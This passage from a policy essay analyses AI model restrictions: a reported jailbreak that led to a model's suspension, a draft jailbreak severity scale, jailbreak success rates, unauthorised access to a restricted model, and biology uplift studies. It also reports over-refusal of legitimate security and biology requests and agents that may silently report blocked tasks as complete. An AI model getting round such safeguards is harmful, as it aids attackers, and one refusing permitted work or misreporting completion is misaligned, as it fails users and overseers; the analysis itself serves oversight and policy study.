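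The last omission matters most, because officials were worried about what the bypass could lead to. They said they had run their own tests but never published them. The public evidence favours Anthropic partly because only Anthropic released any.

CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards, which Anthropic reported, makes it less likely that a small bypass would have grown into a large one. But that view concerns how hard the safeguards are to defeat, so it isn't evidence of what an attacker would gain by defeating them.

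Independent testing gives some support to the view that the safeguards were strong. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI published these results four weeks after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, so they may not apply to the June version.

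The same test weakens the case for suspending Fable 5. An attacker who can't get past its safeguards can spend $300 on a model with weaker ones. Suspending the best-protected model therefore helps only if it is much more capable than the poorly protected ones and its safeguards are likely to fail.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Amazon's finding less mildly than Anthropic did. It says the researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. It also discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, serves on Amazon's board. The article offers no evidence beyond what Anthropic had acknowledged, and both descriptions could fit the same output, since code that demonstrates a flaw can also be the first part of an attack.

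### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Software companies have a common way to discuss how bad a flaw is, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposed jailbreak scale on it, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* In the early draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5 came back, the levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

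- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds specialists up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
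- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for instance when the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

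The table applies the draft to Amazon's finding and to an invented severe case.

| | Amazon's finding, on Anthropic's evidence | Invented severe jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker public models produced the same results | Top score: the model finds flaws in hospital software that no other public tool can find, and writes working exploits |
| Breadth | More than one flaw, and possibly many kinds of code | Many products and types of flaw |
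| Ease of weaponisation | Mixed: simple to prompt, but people had to finish the work by hand | High: it works at the first attempt and the model does nearly everything |
| Discoverability | Low while Amazon's report was private, high once the press described it | Full marks: someone has posted it on a public forum |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The scale separates the two cases clearly, but mostly because of its rule that the other measures don't count when capability gain is zero. Amazon's finding would have scored some points on those measures. If an assessor had given it even one point for capability gain, those points would have counted, and the finding might have ended up well above the bottom level. If Anthropic and the government had used this scale in June, they would probably have argued about that one score. That would still have been an improvement, because they could have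 tested the capability gain together.

A score also depends on when it is assigned. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have been a serious danger, but one that finds it today adds no danger because every security scanner detects it.

This moving baseline makes sense for judging one model but can mislead when applied to a whole industry. Suppose five companies release equally strong models in the same month. Each can score its own jailbreaks at zero because attackers could use the other four models instead, although together the five have given attackers a great deal. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, treats the choice of baseline as an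 open question. An official deciding whether to suspend one model should compare it with the models that will stay online, while someone deciding what the whole industry may release should use the tools people had before any of those models existed as the baseline.

It is also unclear who should score jailbreaks. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee any action (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). A company that scores jailbreaks of its own product has the same conflict of interest that Anthropic had in June. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common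 scale makes scores easier to compare, but the conflict remains unless someone independent assigns them.

Anthropic already tries to account for capability gain in Fable 5's filters. It wants them to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, while letting it find at least some of the others. But when a user submits new code, nobody knows yet which flaws it contains or which other models could find them. Filtering therefore relies on a guess based on the request, and will sometimes block work that offers an attacker no gain.

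### How far behind the open-weight models are

No order can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so these models set a minimum for what attackers can do. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated how far they trail the best closed models at hacking by finding the earlier closed model that each one matched. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks that test particular skills as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, released seven months before it. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

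The Decoder reports that tests by the American center CAISI since early 2025 also show Chinese models improving but staying behind American ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release.

The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3, which its developer released in July with a plan to publish the weights that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached between 28 and 29. It still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the average may matter little to an attacker who can try many times.

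These results suggest that restricting a frontier model mostly just delays attackers. If open-weight models keep following four to seven months behind, a restriction can withhold a new ability from attackers for about that long. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this sort of interval a "defender's window", in which defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. The delay helps only if defenders use it, so a restriction that also takes the model away from them, as the June order did, wastes part of it.

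The window may be longer for the strongest models. GLM-5.2 matched models that had been on general sale, and the gap to a restricted model such as Mythos 5 could be wider. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test UK AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. Amazon's finding offered attackers little in June, but a serious jailbreak of a model this strong might offer them more now.

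### What attackers have been using

The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, which lets an AI model work through an attack on its own. They combined it with cheap, capable open models or with hosted-model access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

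This is fairly strong evidence that restricting the best models would not have stopped most of that autumn's attacks. The attackers needed a model to search persistently for an exposed password rather than to find flaws nobody else can find, and open-weight models could already do that kind of search.

But the NCSC's account also shows a gap in Anthropic's test for capability gain. The agency said the new tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little. These advantages help attackers even if the model finds nothing they couldn't have found by hand. Anthropic tested only whether weaker models could reach the same result. Its comparison would not have shown whether Fable 5 was ten times faster, though that speed could help an attacker with thousands of targets.

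Resellers are a problem for both providers and governments because a country ban or an identity check applies to the person who opens the account, and a reseller's customers never open one. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets were also selling jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services. Restrictions still make access more expensive and less convenient for these buyers, which may deter some.

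Some skilled attackers have preferred hosted models to open ones. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that used its models, and it later gave the group behind the campaign the highest possible risk score. The group could have used an open-weight model that nobody monitors, but it accepted the risk of detection, presumably because Claude was better or easier to use. This is one of the better reasons to think that restrictions on hosted models hinder attackers, although open-weight models were further behind hosted ones then than they are now.

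A provider's own records can't show how much its restrictions hinder attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid being monitored. If Anthropic bans 100 accounts and 90 of their owners switch to an open-weight model, its records will show 100 successful bans but not the 90 switches.

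### Leaks from trusted access

Restricted models also reach people who aren't approved to use them. A small group from a private Discord channel got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model's restricted release, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access about two weeks later but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign of any effect on its core systems.

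The strictest access list of the time failed on its first day to keep out people who were apparently just curious. An intelligence service would have more money and patience, so it is plausible that a China-linked group gained access to Mythos, as the White House suspected in June. Officials never published evidence of this.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of firms that have access. About 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June. If each had a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. Giving more firms access helps more defenders but pushes that chance closer to 100%.

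Leaks are also the best argument for being able to suspend a hosted model. If a provider knows that intruders are using a model but can't find how they got in, it can shut them out by turning the model off for everyone. This works only while the intruders don't have the weights. In the April leak, the group didn't have the weights and was using Anthropic's copy of the model.

### Why biology may be different

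The evidence on hacking doesn't apply to biology, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as information. Researchers have tested whether AI models help with each of these, and the results are mixed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% in the internet group, which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but chance could explain that too. The best estimate was that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The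 trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI more than doubled novices' chances or slightly reduced them.

Novices gained far more from AI in a study that involved only computer work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, and about 90% of them reported little difficulty in getting risky information despite the models' safeguards. The two studies are consistent if AI is good at supplying knowledge but novices still lack the practical skill to use it in a lab.

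Experts already have that skill, so they might gain more. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 can predict which changes to a virus's shell will work, which suggests it could help specialists. Both results measure what a model can do alone, not how much an expert achieves by using one. In August 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for models that could help develop novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

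All three studies used models that are now old. The laboratory trial would be reassuring about a model from mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about models from December 2026.

The evidence is uncertain, but the case for restriction may be stronger in biology than in hacking. When a model finds a software flaw, the software's maker can fix it and send the fix to every customer within days, so wide access helps defenders as well as attackers. People can't be protected from a new pathogen that quickly, because a new vaccine takes months at best. A pandemic could also do far more damage than almost any cyberattack. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, a suspension that cost users $50 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that pandemic by more than one in 20,000.

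That last calculation is also a reason for caution. Nobody can measure a change of one in 20,000, so an official could use the same calculation to justify almost any restriction. Governments can also intervene at the physical steps, for example at the companies that make DNA to order, so they have to compare a restriction on a model with those measures too.

Biology restrictions have the same limit as cyber ones, because strict filters on Fable 5 do little to stop a determined person who can use another strong model. Gray Swan, a safety company, tests how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with biological weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a rate of 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have about a 72% chance of at least one success, unless Google noticed and closed the account first.

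The cryptographer Bruce Schneier expects the problem to get worse. He argues that people who spend years learning to handle viruses usually absorb a professional ethic, but AI can now supply the ability without the training. He thinks companies' safeguards won't work in the long term because people will run small open-source models on their own computers (Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*). If he is right, biology restrictions also give only temporary protection, and governments should use that time to work on vaccines, disease monitoring and controls on materials.

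### Evidence that would settle the question

Comparing attack rates before and after the June suspension would reveal very little about whether it worked. Suppose investigators normally record 200 AI-assisted break-ins a month. They would expect about 120 in 18 days, the length of the suspension, and chance alone could easily move that number by 20 in either direction. Even if nothing else had changed that month, the suspension would have had to prevent nearly a fifth of the attacks for anyone to notice.

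The record since then is also hard to interpret. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, experts still had not seen exploitation of flaws rise to match the surge in discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. These statements can all be true, since AI-assisted attacks could have increased while the total stayed about the same, or victims could have been slow to report.

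The NCSC attributed the rise to attack software, open models and resold access, some of which could have been to Claude. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September with looser cyber filters, but the timing alone doesn't establish that it contributed. Investigators can identify the model used only from the records of individual attacks, and they should publish this whenever they can establish it.

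Underground prices would be another useful measure. Criminals can run an open-weight model for little more than the cost of computing. If they pay ten times as much for stolen access to a restricted model, they evidently think it is much more useful. If stolen access sells for about the same, the restriction probably withholds little that they want.

The best evidence about a particular jailbreak would be an independent version of Anthropic's comparison. A body such as UK AISI could give several models the same unfamiliar code, with no hints and an equal budget, and publish how often each succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs. Testers could do this within days, soon enough to help decide whether to keep a model offline.

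Attack rates will never show whether restrictions keep dangerous biological capabilities from attackers, because attacks are too rare and a single one could be catastrophic. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, include trained biologists as well as novices, and use harmless stand-ins for dangerous viruses. They should give some participants a model with its safeguards on and others the same model with them off. The difference between the groups' results would show how much help the safeguards withhold.

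## How often safeguards block legitimate users

Safeguards that slow attackers down also block some legitimate users. Nobody has published how often a current model's safeguards wrongly block requests across all its users. The available figures come from small studies and from providers, and they measure different things.

Estimates differ first in how they define a wrongful block. Anthropic decides which topics its biology classifiers cover and counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on something outside them. Virology is in scope, so if a vaccine researcher's question about a virus goes to a weaker model, Anthropic counts the block as correct, even though the researcher has lost legitimate help. Outside studies mostly start with requests known to be legitimate and count every refusal as wrongful.

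The figures also have different denominators. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5%, was the share of sessions in which a safeguard was triggered, correctly or not. The share of requests blocked could have been far lower, because a long coding session can contain hundreds of requests. Among security professionals, the proportion blocked at least once in a given week could have been far higher.

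### Security defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of defenders, and it tested models from 2024. It analysed 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned contest, so the researchers treated every refusal as wrongful. They counted flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and vague answers that left out usable detail as refusals.

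By that definition the models refused 12.2% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Across tasks, the models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, and none of the requests about reading logs.

The models refused 21.8% of defenders' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claim from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself contributed to the gap, even if defenders also mention permission more often when a task is sensitive. Anyone can claim authorisation, and attackers often do, so a model has some reason to discount the claim. The study also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined such a claim with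 words like "exploit", but its percentages imply that this figure comes from only about ten conversations.

The 12.2% figure is a poor estimate for today's models. The refusals came from the models' own training, whereas Fable 5 also has separate classifiers. The researchers detected refusals by matching phrases, which can count a cautious but helpful answer as a refusal.

The evidence for newer models is mainly Anthropic's own comparisons. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said the new cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. The same announcement also describes the change as around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. This is a different measure, because an intervention can be a correct block. Some of the improvement came from the looser rule on searching for vulnerabilities. Defenders gain either way, but without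 a starting rate they can't tell whether blocks fell from 10% of sessions to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to an Opus model.

### Ordinary programmers

Programmers got more false alarms after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, but Anthropic gave no rate for them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier targets one reported technique and leaves the model's underlying ability intact. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could produce the same results, the classifier added very little security in exchange for those false alarms.

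Programmers may also have seen more false positives once Anthropic stopped secretly weakening some answers about AI development. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. After the change, a spokesperson warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives. Most programmers are probably still better off with a block they can see. Anthropic also promised that flagged API requests would return a reason.

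The best measurement of lost quality comes from comparing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they stopped Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, even though an Opus model took over when they intervened. Chance may account for some of the difference, and the benchmark may contain a higher share of security work than programmers typically do.

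### Life scientists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how far this went. The tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, and counted every blocked question as a false positive. The safeguards blocked 43, or 36%:

- all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes
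- 11 of 15 in virology
- 9 of 15 in college chemistry
- 8 of 15 in college medicine
- none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security

Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The 36% depends on the choice of subjects and doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user met a block. Fifteen questions per subject is also a small sample. If the safeguards blocked 18% of computer security questions, about one in every 20 sets of 15 questions would still have none blocked. The result for high-school biology is much harder to explain by chance, and it matches Anthropic's description of the launch.

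In August Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85%, but said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to Opus 5. In September it described the change more narrowly, as a reduction in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so patients, students and clinicians gained most.

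A fallback model can refuse too. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models would screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 for harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the harmless stand-ins, Opus 4.8 refused 18, and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet 5 also refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins, and Opus 4.8 refused 71. Those refusals obstruct legitimate work as well, because screening requires examining suspicious sequences. Opus 4.8 answered every exam question in the other test, so exam questions probably understate how often professionals encounter refusals.

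### The scientists Anthropic banned

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. One group asked for help with a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Another researcher planned to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The other cases involved relatives of the smallpox virus, animal venoms and redesigned toxins.

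Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, Volz reports in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic banned some of the researchers for evading its restrictions on use from certain countries. Those bans can be correct under the rules even if the science was harmless.

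The classifiers handled these cases unevenly. They blocked the chikungunya application and kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, but let the smallpox-related application through and barely interfered with the venom and toxin work. All five cases involved models other than Fable 5, so they don't show how its stricter filter performs. Anthropic says its classifier is meant to keep known catastrophic weapons out of reach of novices, and can't reliably identify an expert's intent. The company concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

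Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A country-based ban therefore blocks much harmless work along with the worrying projects.

The public figures on mistaken bans don't separate scientists from other users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The January edition listed 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all bans, because only around 3.5% of bans led to an appeal and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Many of the other accounts may have been fakes whose owners expected to lose them. The 42,000 reversals also leave out anyone who was wrongly banned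 and gave up.

Anthropic says a banned user must log in to the banned account and fill in a form to appeal. The company lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a separate ground for a ban, so a scientist banned for that reason may gain nothing by proving that their research was safe.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a fairly accurate classifier blocks can be harmless. For example, if 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will block 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones. Under 5% of its blocks are correct.

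The table shows two ways to improve this. The rows on vetting use three assumptions: vetted professionals send no harmful requests, they account for half of the wrongful flags, and the provider lets them skip the filter.

| Illustrative case | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 990 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| Vetted users skip the filter | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
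| Wrongful-flag rate falls from 2% to 0.2% | 990 | 1,998 | 33.1% |
| Both changes | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |

Vetting helps only a small group, though it helps them a great deal, whereas a more precise classifier helps all users. Letting vetted users skip the filter also adds a risk, because thieves could use stolen professional accounts. If they sent 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests this way, the number blocked would fall from 990 to 891.

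At the starting point, the provider can correctly say that it blocks only about 2% of requests, while its critics can point out that 95% of those blocks are mistakes. Whether the filter is worthwhile also depends on how much harm the blocked requests could do. It stops about 20 harmless requests for each harmful one, which is worth accepting if the harmful request could help someone start a pandemic, but hard to justify if it concerns a software flaw that any open-weight model can find.

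### When another model finishes the work

An automated agent often can't rephrase a blocked request or switch to another tool as a person would, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it may fail silently and report the task complete. An agent also makes many requests, so it is more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once during a task. With a 2% chance of a wrongful flag on each request, an agent that makes 50 requests has a 64% chance of at least one. At 0.2%, the chance is about 10%. Real flags cluster in certain topics, so most agents would be flagged less often than this, and those working on security or biology would be flagged more often.

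The damage from one flag depends on how the developer built the system. In the test with exam questions, Claude Code returned the block as an error message, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a group of agents working together. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, ends a task at the first refusal it detects and scores whatever the agent has produced by then. In Anthropic's own benchmark results, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where the safeguards intervened. On most other tests, an Opus model finished the task instead.

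A fallback to another model can bias research results even when it works smoothly. For example, a team might have used Fable 5 in July to grade the evidence in 10,000 scientific abstracts, and the safeguards might have sent 500 of them, nearly all on virology, to Opus 4.8. If Opus grades more harshly than Fable, virology will appear to have weaker evidence than other fields. Collecting more abstracts won't fix this, because the error will still mostly affect virology.

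The team could find the problem if it had recorded which model graded each abstract, as IntuitionLabs recommends. It still couldn't reproduce the July run in September, because by then the revised classifier would have sent fewer abstracts to the fallback, and the fallback had changed to Opus 5. The team could make grading more consistent by calling one Opus model by name for every abstract. This is reasonable for a study that compares topics, but it gives up some quality because the team wouldn't use the stronger model.

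### Who fails vetting

Trusted access programs should help the people whom filters block most often, but only if those people are admitted. Providers don't publish how many applicants they reject, so the evidence on unequal admission comes mainly from their eligibility rules.

**Independent researchers** often lack the institutional affiliation that a rule requires. Anthropic says that anyone registering for its discounted team plan for scientists must be a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution, so a biologist between jobs doesn't qualify. Anthropic also runs a separate scheme of free credits for scientists, for which it judges proposals and assesses their biosecurity risk, but it treats its decisions as final. For its rare-disease grants, Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might get exemptions. A scientist with the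 same project but no grant would have had to seek access another way.

Anthropic asks a small security company without other credentials to have two certified testers and a year of registration. A firm with 500 staff can easily meet these requirements, while one with three may be unable to. The rules keep out shell companies set up to get access, but they also exclude new firms with skilled people.

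**People outside certain countries** may wait longer for access or be unable to get it. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations while it coordinated with the US government on wider access. A security team in Seoul had to wait even if it held the same certificates as one in Seattle. Scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell can't apply, whatever their credentials.

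Anthropic has reason to consider where applicants work, because the developers of the platform behind the chikungunya application served dozens of life scientists, some with military links, and were back online within days of the ban. But an institution's reputation is a weak test of risk. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and might have passed a check of credentials alone. Reviewers who also looked at the proposed experiments could reject a risky project at a famous institute and approve a safe one from an independent researcher.

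People who fail vetting still face the public filters, and the competition study suggests that they can't get past those filters by explaining themselves. A freelance defender who truthfully tells a model that a client has given permission may get more refusals than one who says nothing.

### The figures that would settle the dispute

The most useful figure would come from a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests, which independent reviewers could sort into three groups: harmful, legitimate but on a restricted topic, and plainly harmless. This would give each group's share to within about three percentage points. Cybersecurity, biology and ordinary coding could be sampled separately so that good results in one field don't obscure bad results in another. Providers already store many of these requests for 30 days, but reviewers would need customers' consent, and the samples would exclude customers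 with zero data retention.

Providers should also publish the number of requests behind each percentage and the share of security and biology professionals who are blocked each week. A body such as UK AISI could keep a private set of harmless requests and use it to test a classifier after every change. The June, July and September versions of Fable's cybersecurity filter would then have comparable scores, which the "60% fewer" figure doesn't provide. Running the same professional tasks with the safeguards on and off would measure how much the safeguards reduce quality, as the Terminal-Bench scores do for programming.

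The totals for bans and vetting need breaking down. Anthropic could report appeals and reversals separately for biology, cybersecurity and location. It could also report trusted-access applications by country, size of organisation and reason for rejection, with the time each decision took. It might have to merge small categories so that nobody could identify an applicant.

These numbers would also help providers choose the right remedy. Providers need better classifiers if most blocked requests are plainly harmless. If most are legitimate requests on restricted topics, even a perfect classifier would block them, and only looser rules or wider admission to trusted access would help.

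## What users lose when a model is withdrawn

A suspension takes away the whole model, while a safeguard blocks only some requests. How much users lose in a suspension depends mostly on what they can use instead. Programmers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 had a strong substitute, and the best study of them found that they finished about as much work without it. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT removed a whole service, and the longest study of programmers there found a clearer loss.

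### Programmers who lost Fable 5

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated the suspension as a natural experiment. Programmers on GitHub propose a change to a project by submitting a "pull request", which somebody has to accept, or merge, before the change is added. Anthropic's programming tool can add a line crediting the Claude model that helped, so Hua could often see which model a developer had used.

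The study followed 297 developers who submitted work crediting Fable 5 during the three days it was first available. It compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 over the same weeks and did not use Fable 5. The table shows what happened to the 297.

| Period in 2026 | Claude-credited submissions that named Fable 5 | All submissions merged within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June, before launch | Not yet released | 92.7% |
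| 9 to 12 June, available | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| 15 to 30 June, suspended | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| 2 to 15 July, restored | 26.9% | 90.5% |

The share of Claude-credited submissions merged within seven days fell when Fable 5 was withdrawn, but it fell again after the model came back, so something else was changing too. To correct for this, Hua compared each developer with their own work in other periods and subtracted whatever changed for the comparison group on the same days. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so access may have had no effect or even lowered the share.

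Access also made no measurable difference to the share of submissions merged within an hour. The developers opened an average of 4.8 submissions a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the return. These daily figures have no reliable comparison group, so the developers might still have done more with Fable 5.

Hua calculated the main result in many other ways, which gave estimates between −0.1 and +3.7 points. Only one estimate, a gain of 3.6 points, was statistically significant. It covered all the developers' submissions and counted each developer equally, so that a few very busy people didn't dominate. The typical developer may therefore have lost a little more than the main estimate, although one significant result among so many could easily be chance.

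Results were similar for five ordinary model upgrades in 2026. Among developers who switched to the newer model, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). This comparison is larger, with 1,208 developers, but weaker in one respect, because the developers chose when to switch.

### Why suspensions can still be expensive

Hua's result is good evidence that these programmers lost little finished work, but it doesn't show that suspensions in general do little harm, mainly because these programmers had a good fallback. About three quarters of their Claude-credited submissions during the suspension named Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, against 80.0% for Fable 5. The study therefore measures the gap between two strong models. It doesn't cover people who have no second model, or whose work only the withdrawn model can do.

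The developers had also had access to Fable 5 for only three days. Few people can rebuild their working habits or their company's software around a model in that time. If the government had suspended it after a year, users would have had many more tools and routines to replace.

The merge rate is also a crude measure of lost work. More than 90% of submissions were merged anyway, so a better model had little room to improve the rate. In a sample of 2,019 submissions from 194 developers, the developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer thought the work was done. A developer who needed three extra hours to reach that point with Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 would count as having lost nothing.

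The main estimate also leaves out much of the developers' work. Only about 7% of their submissions credited Claude during the suspension, down from 16.5% while Fable 5 was available. Some developers may have taken their hardest tasks to another company's model, which the main estimate would miss. Hua repeated the analysis on all submissions and got +0.5 points, but Fable 5 had contributed to so few of them that this comparison could hardly have detected a loss.

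Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tools tasks that the older model can already handle. Most of the 297 did not go straight back to Fable 5, which fits this explanation. But Fable 5's 26.9% share of July submissions probably understates the recovery. One developer's custom credit line, which named no model, accounted for over a quarter of those submissions, and without it Fable 5's share rises to about 37%. Until 7 July, subscribers could also spend only half their weekly allowance on the model. Price may have mattered too. Gizmodo reported that businesses were choosing cheaper models because most only need help with everyday tasks.

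### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI responded to them, and the service returned about four weeks later. Italians had lost all of ChatGPT, not just its newest version, but they could still use GitHub's Copilot and early versions of Claude and Google's Bard. Many also used VPNs to get around the ban. VPNs could not restore access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched it off in every country.

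The earliest study suggested a sharp but brief shock. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half, from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%, for two working days and then recovered. The absolute drop was small because releases are rare, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

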